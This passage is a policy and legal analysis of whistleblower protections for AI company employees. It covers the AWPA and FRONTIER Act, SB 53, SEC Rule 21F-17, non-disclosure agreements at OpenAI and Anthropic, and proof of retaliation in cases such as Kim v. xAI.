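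The FRONTIER Act would also affect which state laws a researcher could rely on. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but says the Act would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally. Section 1102.5 should therefore survive. SB 53's whistleblower section does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so courts might have to decide whether it would survive too. If it did not, Californians would lose their main protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

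The FRONTIER Act would fix much of the AWPA's problem with state law. Developers would owe their main reporting duties to the federal government, so misleading it in a report would probably be a federal violation that the AWPA covers. The two bills would work much better together than either would alone. Passing only the FRONTIER Act could leave some employees with less protection than they have today.

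### How vague a standard can be

"Substantial and specific danger" is a vague phrase, and the researcher has to apply it before knowing how a court would. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used it for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and decided in 2010 that her warning about reduced patrols on a busy road qualified.

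By these criteria, a researcher who reported the failed weapons test seems to have a strong claim. The harm would be extremely serious and could begin soon after release, although its likelihood would depend on whether someone misused the model. A researcher who told a regulator that AI companies were racing recklessly towards superintelligence would have a much weaker claim because the danger is so general. Many of the concerns in the Right to Warn letter would probably need more detail to qualify.

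SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries excludes smaller dangers without making it much easier to predict which reports the law will protect. Researchers can only estimate the casualties of an incident that has not happened, and two competent researchers could disagree about whether the same test suggested 20 deaths or 200.

Broad protection has drawbacks for companies. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could report a doubtful danger, hoping to make the dismissal harder. A company might also keep sensitive results from its own staff if many of them could lawfully disclose those results. The False Claims Act study described earlier offers some reassurance, since larger expected rewards brought more lawsuits without lowering their apparent quality. But those cases concerned fraud against the government, which is easier to define than a dangerous model.

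Trade secrets raise a harder problem. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only "for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as LawAI explains. The results of a weapons test could well be a trade secret. The AWPA protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that a researcher who revealed such results without suspecting a violation had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. A court might reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the purpose of protecting reports of dangers that break no law. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the AWPA covers.

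As a compromise with companies worried about their secrets, LawAI suggests protecting reports of any substantial and specific danger, but only if the employee takes them to a designated government office that can keep them secure. This seems reasonable, because a mistaken report does little damage if only a few officials read it. The law should still protect employees who report violations of law elsewhere, because those who distrust the office would otherwise have no protected way to report them.

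### Whether the law should protect public disclosure

None of the US laws and bills in the table clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues would add this protection to the AWPA in any of three situations:

1. The person has already reported inside the company or to the authorities, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
2. They reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
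3. They reasonably believe that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They would exclude classified information. They describe direct public disclosure as unprecedented in US whistleblower law, which is true of the main private-sector statutes but not of the law for federal employees. That law protected Chambers after she spoke to a newspaper, though she did not get her job back until 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

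The argument for public disclosure is strongest when the authorities cannot or will not act. A regulator might have no power over a lawful danger, or might not want to embarrass a company that the government depends on. The researcher would then have to choose between staying silent and losing all protection. If staff could go public, companies and regulators might also take confidential reports more seriously.

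The main argument against protecting public disclosures is that nobody can take them back. LawAI warns that a law protecting the publication of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them. Competitors could also learn valuable secrets. These risks are much greater for a frontier model than for most products, because details of how a model failed a weapons test might help someone build a weapon. Excluding classified information from protection does not solve this, because a private company's test results are usually not classified.

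The third situation is also too broad. Many people who consider reporting a violation reasonably fear retaliation, so the exception could let them skip the confidential channels. The EU directive has a similar exception, but it concerns the risk of retaliation for reporting to the authorities. An employee who fears only their own manager is expected to go to the regulator, and can go public if the regulator takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.

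A narrower rule could protect the warning without protecting the disclosure of every detail. If the state had ignored a confidential report, or the danger was too urgent to wait, the researcher could tell a journalist that the company had left a failed biological-weapons test out of its summary to the state. They would lose protection if they also published the prompts, the scientific instructions or the model weights. Some warnings would be harder to believe without that evidence, but a journalist could ask the company and the regulator whether the test took place.

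## Stopping agreements that silence people before they report

A researcher may have a legal right to report a misleading safety summary but stay silent because they signed a contract that seems to forbid reporting it. Courts would often refuse to enforce such a contract against someone who reported a violation to a regulator, but this only helps researchers who know that and can afford to defend themselves if the company sues anyway.

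### Why an unenforceable promise can still silence someone

Suppose a former employee holds $4 million in vested shares, and their exit agreement lets the company cancel the shares if the employee discloses anything confidential. No court would enforce that term against a report to a regulator. But an employee who doesn't know that, and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing the shares, will act as if reporting would cost them $400,000.

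An employee who knows the law expects a smaller loss. If they think there is a 20% chance that the company would sue anyway, and that defending the case would cost $300,000, their expected loss is $60,000. Telling employees their rights would remove most of the loss expected by those who don't know the law, but it would not reduce this $60,000. To reduce that, a law has to make it expensive for companies to sue, or to use the term at all.

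In March 2026, GAO wrote that most of the specialists it interviewed said unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage people from reporting. They said courts probably wouldn't enforce broadly worded agreements, but employees may not understand this. Two added that lawyers' fees may deter people from finding out what their agreement allows.

This evidence comes from interviews with four federal agencies and six organisations that GAO picked for their experience, including the support groups Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project. By "most", GAO meant at least four of the six organisations. The organisations are well placed to know why people hesitate to report, but GAO did not measure how many employees stay silent because of an agreement.

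The most direct evidence came from officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. People had told these officials that an agreement prevented them from talking to the agency, and some refused to cooperate or limited what they said. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, sometimes because their agreement required it, and this gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC announced in June 2023 that it considered terms unenforceable if they impede its investigations, but GAO does not say whether people became more willing to talk afterwards.

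### The waiver clause in the AWPA

Under the AWPA, as the U.S. Senate published it, no contract, workplace policy or condition of employment could take away or change an employee's rights and remedies. Even an employee who had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration could still complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, reads the clause as overriding non-disclosure agreements too.

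The clause would apply from the day an employee signed the agreement. But it preserves rights against retaliation, so in practice it helps employees only after they have made a protected report and the company has punished them for it. The bill sets no penalty for a company that keeps a silencing term in its contracts.

The AWPA also bans threats, but only those made because of something the employee has already done, such as reporting a violation. OpenAI warned departing staff that not having signed its exit agreement could harm their equity, whether or not they had reported anything. The AWPA would probably not have covered that warning.

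AIWI wants Congress to amend the bill in five areas, including penalties. Congress could make it illegal to put silencing terms in an agreement, as the SEC already has for terms that stop people from reporting securities violations.

### How Rule 21F-17 works

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 took effect in August 2011, a year after Congress created the agency's whistleblower programme. According to the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a page on the government's website of federal regulations, "No person may take any action to impede an individual" who wants to communicate "directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation of securities law. Each part of the rule affects how far it reaches:

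- "No person" includes private companies and individual managers. Cooley PubCo's *Rule 21F-17(a)* describes a case against a co-founder of NS8, a privately held company that made fraud-detection technology.
- "Any action" includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to, but it isn't limited to contracts. The SEC alleged that the NS8 co-founder had restricted an employee's access to company IT systems after the employee raised a concern.
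- "An individual" can be a customer or an investor as well as an employee.
- "Directly" means that a company can't insist on approving the contact first. JD Supra describes a 2021 settlement with a broker whose compliance manual told staff to get approval before communicating with any regulator.
- "Commission staff" excludes every other recipient. The rule does not protect a call to California's Attorney General, a member of Congress or a journalist.

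The rule exempts certain confidential information about a lawyer's representation of a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, a second paragraph lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers for consent.

A company can break the rule even if nobody stayed silent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) involved about 148 people, including senior executives, who had signed separation agreements with the shoe retailer in return for severance pay. The agreements expressly allowed them to file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up any award they might receive for doing so.

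The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced this term or anyone had declined to report because of it. It still found a violation, because people had to give up possible awards to receive their severance. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement contained a similar waiver, so it might not have satisfied the rule even though it allowed people to contact government agencies.

The SEC has also objected to less obvious terms. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes an SEC settlement with an employer that paid severance only to people who stated they had not filed a complaint against it with any federal agency. Someone who had secretly complained to the SEC would have had to lie, give up the money or reveal themselves.

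### How the SEC has enforced the rule

The SEC's first action over an attempt to impede reports was against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. GAO found that the SEC had brought 32 such actions by November 2024, including 11 in the 2024 fiscal year, more than in any earlier year.

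J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, in January 2024 over confidentiality agreements that it had asked brokerage customers to sign. Because the case involved customers, it is weak evidence of how much the SEC would fine a company for silencing employees.

Most companies have settled, so courts have rarely had to decide what counts as impeding someone. The National Law Review found one decision, in which a federal court in New York rejected an argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". Another court could disagree, particularly in a case like Foot Locker's, where the agreement allowed reports and nobody could identify one it had prevented.

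The SEC has used the rule much less since 2025. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first since January 2025 and the first under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The company paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each agreement. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calls this a significant decrease from many earlier penalties for similar violations.

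Part of the decline reflects a fall in SEC enforcement overall, from 784 actions in the 2023 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). But these cases fell more steeply, from 11 in a year to one in 16 months. In its annual results, the SEC (2026) emphasised fraud and the amount of harm to investors, and cases over contract terms that nobody has enforced don't fit those priorities well.

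A penalty of $1,000 per agreement would matter little to a leading AI company. If the SEC charged OpenAI at that rate for the 500 or so people who may have signed its exit agreements, the total would be about $500,000, less than a third of the lowest press estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo's equity. The money would go to the US Treasury, as Foot Locker's penalty did, not to the people who signed.

The rule also covers only securities violations. Private companies can commit these too, for instance by misleading investors. A researcher who believed that a developer had hidden a failed weapons test from its investors could therefore rely on the rule when contacting the SEC. If the developer had misled only the state of California, the rule probably wouldn't help.

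Congress could fix this by adding the same ban to the AWPA, so that no employer could impede a report the bill protects. It would also have to decide who enforces the ban. Under the AWPA, complaints go to the Labor Department, whose Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told GAO that it doesn't act directly against restrictive agreements unless an employer uses them to retaliate. But OSHA does refuse to close a retaliation complaint if the settlement would stop the employee from reporting to the government.

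The SEC's record suggests that Congress shouldn't rely on an agency alone. Letting people who signed an illegal term sue for a fixed sum, perhaps $10,000 each, would give companies some reason to comply even when regulators have other priorities. This might also encourage lawsuits over old templates that did no harm, but Congress could reduce that risk by first giving companies 60 days to correct a term and tell everyone who had signed it.

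### The complaint against OpenAI

The 2024 complaint to the SEC, mentioned earlier, came from one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chair on 1 July, and the Washington Post reported on the letter 12 days later. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

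- non-disparagement terms that made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The second allegation is the most serious, because an employee who asks for consent reveals the report to the company. It is also hard to reconcile with the standard exit agreement, which let people give information to government agencies. The allegation may concern a different document, such as an employment contract. The complaint is confidential, so outsiders can't check.

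The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to inspect every contract that contained a non-disclosure term. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all current and former staff about the violations and about their right to go to the SEC. This notice would probably have done the most for people who had already signed, since OpenAI could have paid a fine without telling them that they were free to speak.

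Members of Congress then sent OpenAI three letters. On 22 July, five senators asked whether the company would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They also asked it to remove any other terms that could punish staff for raising concerns in public, such as its power to keep people out of tender offers.

On 1 August, Grassley (2024), the senator who later sponsored the AWPA, asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. An answer might have shown whether the alleged consent requirement had stopped anyone from reporting, but not how many people had decided against asking.

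OpenAI replied to the five senators on 31 July. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan described the reply in their own letter (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI said it had voided its non-disparagement terms, told staff so in May and followed up in July. It also said its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency.

Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. An employee whose contract requires the company's consent but whose handbook does not would have to guess which one a court would follow. A company can also usually change a handbook without asking its staff.

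Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for its agreements twice in July but had not received them by the start of August, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have declined to investigate, may have closed an investigation without announcing it, or may still be investigating.

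### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's promises in 2024 were not entirely consistent. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company had voided non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees", but NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company's letter to the senators kept the May memo's exception for mutual promises. Altman also said the company had voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

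Employers and departing executives often exchange mutual promises when they settle a dispute, so the exception may apply to some of the most senior people, including those who left after a disagreement over safety.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company was removing them from its standard agreements. He said that people who had signed such terms were free to disclose that fact, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, the company promised that any future non-disparagement term would allow staff to raise safety concerns in public and to disclose that the term existed.

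This promise goes further than Rule 21F-17 because it covers public criticism. But it covers only criticism about safety, and former employees might struggle to tell what counts. Someone who accuses an executive of lying to the board about a product's revenue might not be protected, even if they think the lie suggests the executive would also mislead people about safety.

### Trade secrets, model weights and hazardous information

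Both companies kept their confidentiality agreements, and it would be unreasonable to expect otherwise. Competitors could copy a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone who obtained model weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not get the weights back. The records of a biological-weapons test might contain instructions that would help a terrorist.

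The need to protect secrets doesn't justify a broad non-disparagement term. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing a secret, and a confidentiality agreement still binds them if they go into detail. A company's interest in its reputation is much weaker than its interest in keeping weapons instructions private, and it conflicts directly with the public's interest in hearing about violations.

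Confidentiality agreements are harder to deal with, because a useful report usually contains confidential information. A common proposal is to let people disclose that information to officials and lawyers in confidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already does this for reports of suspected violations of law, through the 2016 immunity described earlier. The immunity applies under both federal and state trade-secret law, and a person who later sues over retaliation can use the secret in court if they file it under seal.

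The Act also requires employers to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that leaves it out can still sue them for revealing a secret, but can't recover extra damages or its legal fees under the Act. The incentive is mild, since a company that mainly wants to frighten people may not care about recovering its fees.

Confidential reporting answers most of the companies' objection. A competitor learns nothing if an official reads about a training method and keeps it secret. For employees, however, the Act has two gaps besides its failure to cover dangers that break no law:

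1. It gives immunity under trade-secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract. A company could sue over the confidentiality agreement instead, and the employee would have to persuade a court that enforcing it would be against public policy.
2. It may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case, because it couldn't yet tell whether he had met the conditions for immunity.

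Because of the second gap, an employee could still face a $300,000 legal bill like the one described earlier. Congress could reduce this risk by extending the immunity to contract claims and making a company pay the employee's legal costs if it sues over a report that turns out to be protected.

Companies' remaining worry is that a regulator may not keep a confidential report secure. Model weights could be much less safe in a regulator's email system than on the developer's own servers. But a researcher almost never needs to hand over the weights. To report that a company left a failed test out of its summary, they can give the test's name, date and result, and the regulator can demand the rest from the company. If someone stole the weights, the access logs would be better evidence of the theft than the weights themselves.

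A law could therefore protect employees who describe a problem to any official on its list, but let them send model weights and working weapons instructions only to an office equipped to store them. The AWPA makes no such distinction. It protects information given to any member of Congress, whether or not it is given in confidence, and its only limit is that the report must be a "lawful act".

### Rewriting a confidentiality clause

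Here is an invented example of a clause that would probably deter people from reporting:

> You will not disclose any non-public information about the Company to any third party without the Company's prior written consent. If anyone, including a government body, asks you for such information, you will tell the Company at once. Nothing in this agreement limits rights that the law does not allow you to waive.

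The last sentence may help the company's lawyers in court, but it tells employees nothing unless they already know which rights those are. The consent requirement resembles the one that the OpenAI whistleblowers alleged, and the duty to tell the company would cause the problem that FTC officials described. A version that permits reports could read:

> You will keep the Company's confidential information secret. You may still report a suspected violation of law, or a serious danger to the public, to any government agency or member of Congress, and answer their questions. You do not need to ask or tell the Company. You may show your own lawyer any document you need advice about, and you may keep any award for reporting. The Company will not sue you, cancel your equity or exclude you from a share sale for doing any of this. You may send model weights and weapons instructions only to an office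 that the government has approved to receive them.

An employee could understand this version without hiring a lawyer. It protects the training methods and other secrets from competitors and journalists as well as the first version does. It also covers equity, which a clause copied from an ordinary company's template would probably leave out.

The final sentence is the riskiest because it could impede a report to the SEC and break Rule 21F-17 if the SEC had no approved office. Having Congress set that limit would be safer than having each company write its own.

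Some laws already require wording of this kind. According to GAO, California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, requires any agreement that employees sign when they leave, if it contains a non-disparagement term, to state that nothing in it prevents them from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. The statement covers disclosures to anyone, including journalists, but not warnings about a dangerous model that is legal.

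Agreements can still omit required wording. Government Executive (2026) reports that an inspector general examined five non-disclosure agreements written by the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth lacked the current required wording. Foot Locker began removing its award waiver from its templates in March 2024 but missed some of them until June.

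Debevoise advises companies to check equity agreements, tender documents and training materials as well as employment contracts. At an AI company, the equity documents may matter most, because they can let the company cancel or buy back shares. So that protection doesn't depend on these checks, a law could treat every such agreement as if it contained the permission to report. Companies would also have to send the wording to everyone still bound by an older agreement, since someone who left in 2021 is unlikely to see a template corrected in 2026.

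## Proving retaliation and getting relief in time

A researcher who is punished after making a protected report still has to show that the two are connected. Few managers write down that they dismissed someone for speaking up, so the researcher usually has to prove a motive using evidence that the company holds. The researcher may also need a decision before their visa runs out or they lose most of an equity grant.

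### The steps of a claim

The traditional order of proof, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), has three stages:

1. The employee shows that they made a protected report, that the employer took an adverse action against them, and that the report caused the action.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the action, with some evidence for it.
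3. The employee shows that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for retaliation.

The employee also has to show that the employer knew about the report, which can be harder if they reported anonymously. California's section 1102.5 reduces this problem by also covering employers who only believe that someone has reported or may report, according to the text in LegiScan's *Protected employee conduct* (2023). An employee therefore doesn't have to prove that their manager was certain who had made the report.

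Dismissal is clearly an adverse action. A poor review or a smaller equity grant may also count, but the employee must first show that it was worse than the one they would otherwise have received.

The hardest part of a retaliation case is often proving that the employer punished the worker for reporting. The senator who proposed SB 497 said that California's Labor Commissioner had dismissed just over 90% of retaliation claims, largely because workers couldn't prove their employer's motive. Many of those claims may have been weak, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost despite suffering retaliation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that courts can infer that an employer's stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext from its timing, who decided on it and how well the employee had been performing.

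An AI company may have an additional defence, because section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating trade-secret confidentiality. The company could say that it dismissed a researcher for copying test records, not for reporting what the records revealed.

### The contributing-factor standard

Under the AWPA, an employee would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that their report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, meaning that it more likely than not played some part. Gitau and colleagues regard this as best practice. If the employee succeeded, the burden of proof would shift to the employer.

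SB 53 uses the same standard for its covered employees. According to the text published by FindLaw, once the employee shows that reporting was a contributing factor in the developer's action, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Employers face the same burden under section 1102.5 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

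Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a report played some part in a dismissal, and a 70% chance that the company would have dismissed the person anyway. The result depends on who has to prove what:

- If the employee must prove that they would have kept their job without the report, they lose, because the chance of that is only 30%.
- If the employee must prove only a contributing factor, and the company must then show that it would probably have dismissed them anyway, the company wins.
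- If the company must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence, the employee probably wins. Courts don't attach a number to this standard, but it means that something is highly probable, and 70% may not be enough.

In this example, the contributing-factor standard helps the employee only because the company's defence is also harder to prove. The drawback is that the employee wins even though the company would probably have dismissed them anyway. Accepting some results like this is reasonable because the company controls most of the evidence and can record its reasons before it acts.

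### California's 90-day presumption

SB 497, which California passed in 2023, created a presumption that an employer who acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected activity did so because of that activity, unless the employer rebuts it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reads the law as requiring the employee to show only that the employer knew about the activity and then took the adverse action.

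The presumption is weaker than the bill's author suggested. The author said that employers would have to prove a legitimate reason, but according to the committee's analysis, they would only have to produce evidence of one. After that, the employee would again have to show that the reason was a pretext. In the committee's example, an employer catches a worker stealing the day after the worker exercises a legal right. The presumption would apply, but the employer could easily rebut it with evidence of the theft.

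SB 497 put the presumption in section 98.6, which also prohibits retaliation for conduct covered by the chapter containing section 1102.5. The committee wrote in its analysis that section 1102.5 already had a presumption, but the enacted text of that section contains none. An employee who reports a violation may therefore want to sue under both sections, using section 98.6 for the presumption and section 1102.5 for the heavier burden it places on the employer.

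The presumption may not cover reports under SB 53. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the act's employee protections under a new Chapter 5.1, while section 98.6 names Chapter 5. But section 98.6 also covers people who exercise "any rights afforded them", which the committee interprets as rights under the Labor Code. SB 53's protections are in that code, so a court could apply the presumption to them. California could settle the question by adding Chapter 5.1 to section 98.6.

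Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a 90-day presumption to the AWPA. The presumption would probably help less under the AWPA than under the traditional test, because close timing is already good evidence that a report played some part. But it would still give researchers a rule they could understand before reporting.

A coalition of employers opposed the California presumption because courts already consider timing. It cited cases in which a three-month gap was too long to suggest a link, and others in which the employee received a raise or promotion between the report and the adverse action. These are good reasons to let employers rebut the presumption, but they don't show that employees should have to prove the link from the start.

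### Devin Kim's case against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which gives only his side of the dispute.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and was leading a team by December. He alleges he complained that month about a lack of resources for safety. In January and July 2025, he warned that xAI's Grok model could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He moved full-time to the safety team in July, and in August he sent the legal department a report concluding that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised him, also received a copy.

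On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Elon Musk on the work. According to the complaint, Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders the following week, but Ba dismissed him on Monday, saying the safety project was "not working out". Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, objected by phone during the meeting. Kim says Hendrycks told him that night that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal.

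xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters article in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither a formal answer from the companies nor a court ruling on Kim's claims appears to be public as of early December 2026.

If the allegations are true, Kim has strong evidence on timing and knowledge. Ba had received the report and made the decisions Kim was criticising, and he dismissed Kim one working day after Kim spoke to Musk. The 90-day period before the dismissal runs from 17 June 2025, so it includes the complaints from July onwards but not those from December and January.

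xAI could argue that Kim had been raising concerns for nine months without losing his job, and that Ba ended a project he considered unproductive. The complaint may even support this second argument, because it alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless". A manager who closes a safety project because he thinks safety work is a waste of time may be making a terrible decision without punishing anyone for reporting a violation.

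Kim must also show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting violations of law. One provision he cites, that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, reads more like a statement of policy than a duty a company can break. He also cites consumer protection laws and a federal law on sharing information about weapons. SB 53 wouldn't help him because California enacted it two weeks after his dismissal.

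Hendrycks could be an important witness, but xAI may question his independence because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. Ba left xAI for the University of Toronto in February 2026, according to Financial Express. Messages from September 2025 could therefore be more useful to the court than what either man remembers.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

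In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. They present the case as part of a pattern of silencing at AI companies, but the public facts they give don't establish which account is right.

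Unlike xAI's alleged reason for dismissing Kim, OpenAI's reason concerns something other than the executive's safety work. If a colleague complained before she objected to the launch, and OpenAI had dismissed other managers for similar conduct, its defence would be much stronger. A court would have more reason to suspect that the stated reason was a pretext if the complaint came later, or if the managers she had criticised decided how to handle it.

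She would first have to show that her objection was a protected report. Concern about a risky but lawful launch might not qualify under section 1102.5. The table assumes that both people made protected reports.

| Standard | On facts like Kim's | On facts like the OpenAI executive's |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional three-stage test | He proves that his reports caused the dismissal and that the project's failure was a pretext | She proves that her objection caused the dismissal and that the discrimination finding was a pretext |
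| The same test with a 90-day presumption | He shows knowledge and timing, xAI produces evidence of its reason, and he proves that it was a pretext | She shows knowledge and timing, OpenAI produces evidence of discrimination, and she proves that it was a pretext |
| Contributing factor, with a clear-and-convincing defence | He proves that his reports played some part, and xAI must prove that it would have dismissed him anyway | She proves that her objection played some part, and OpenAI must prove that it would have dismissed her over the alleged discrimination alone |

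The third standard would probably help Kim more, because xAI could find it hard to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway over a vague judgement about a project. OpenAI could meet the same burden if it has records of a careful investigation from before the objection.

An employee who has committed misconduct can still suffer retaliation. A company might ignore a manager's misconduct for years and act on it only after she opposes a launch. She can lose under the traditional test because the misconduct is real. Under the third standard, the outcome depends on whether the company would have dismissed her at that time if she had not objected.

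### Why senior staff are hard cases

Senior researchers' jobs depend heavily on judgement, so their managers may assess them on whether they chose a promising research direction or worked well with other leaders. Such assessments can change quickly for honest reasons, and a manager can easily invent a poor one after a researcher reports a violation. Research leaders usually have no figures to prove that a poor review was false, as a salesperson who met every target would.

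Companies can also remove senior people during a reorganisation. Suppose eight of the 40 people in similar posts have raised concerns, and the company cuts four posts, all held by people from that group of eight. If the company had chosen at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,300, so the employees would have strong evidence of retaliation. But if the company abolishes its only post of head of safety evaluations, that person has no colleagues in similar posts to be compared with.

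The quiet exclusion that some AI insiders expect is even harder to prove, because each missed meeting or lost project may seem too minor to challenge. A year later, the researcher has achieved less, so the company can justify giving them a smaller equity grant.

The 90-day presumption works poorly in this situation. If a researcher reports in February and receives a reduced equity grant in December, the reduction falls far outside the period, even if their exclusion began in March. A company could also wait until day 91 to retaliate. For senior staff, Congress could extend the presumption through the first pay and equity review after the report, and treat removal from a project as an adverse action when it substantially reduces someone's responsibilities or future pay.

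If the law presumed that a dismissal within 90 days of a report was retaliatory, the presumption would cover almost any dismissal of someone whose job is to raise concerns. A safety leader who reports a possible violation every month, for example, will always have made a report in the past 90 days, so a court could infer little from the timing. It could learn more from whether the last report was unusual, such as the first to accuse an executive or the first sent to a regulator.

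Employees could prove more of these cases if companies had to record, at the time, their reasons for dismissing senior staff, removing them from projects or reducing their equity. A court could treat a missing record as evidence against the company. This would add paperwork, but large companies already document many of these decisions. The records would also spare honest managers from reconstructing their reasoning two years later.

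### Arbitration

When they join a company, many employees agree to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Arbitration can be faster and keep trade secrets out of public court records. But it also keeps the allegations private, so colleagues may never learn that someone else reported the same problem or that the company lost.

The AWPA's waiver clause would override such agreements. California cannot easily override them itself because federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements.

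SpaceX's dispute with eight former engineers shows how much a federal exception to arbitration can matter. The company dismissed them in 2022 after they helped write an open letter criticising Elon Musk's sexually charged posts. On 10 November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that they could stay in open court despite having signed arbitration agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*. *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration* (Varona, 2026) reports that the court did not require them to "adequately allege" sexual harassment first.

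The engineers succeeded because a 2022 federal law exempts sexual harassment and assault disputes from forced arbitration. An engineer fired for reporting a dangerous model could not rely on that law. If Kim signed an arbitration agreement, xAI may be able to ask the court to enforce it.

### Delay

The SpaceX engineers have spent more than two years in court without a decision on whether the company retaliated. The appeals court ruled 53 months after the letter, which is longer than a typical four-year vesting schedule, and it decided only where the engineers could bring their claims. SpaceX can still challenge the claims themselves, according to IBTimes UK.

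Under the AWPA, employees would first file complaints with the Labor Department. Sarbanes-Oxley complaints also start there, but an employee can move to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. The senior researcher in the worked example, whose $6 million grant vests over four years, would lose about $750,000 in equity if vesting stopped for 180 days. They would probably have found another job by then, and a researcher on a work visa might already have had to leave the country.

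OSHA, which handles these complaints for the department, dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, according to figures cited in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018). Employees did not necessarily win the other 44%, and some of the dismissed complaints may have been filed too late or fallen outside the law. But a researcher deciding whether to report could reasonably conclude that the department is unlikely to protect them.

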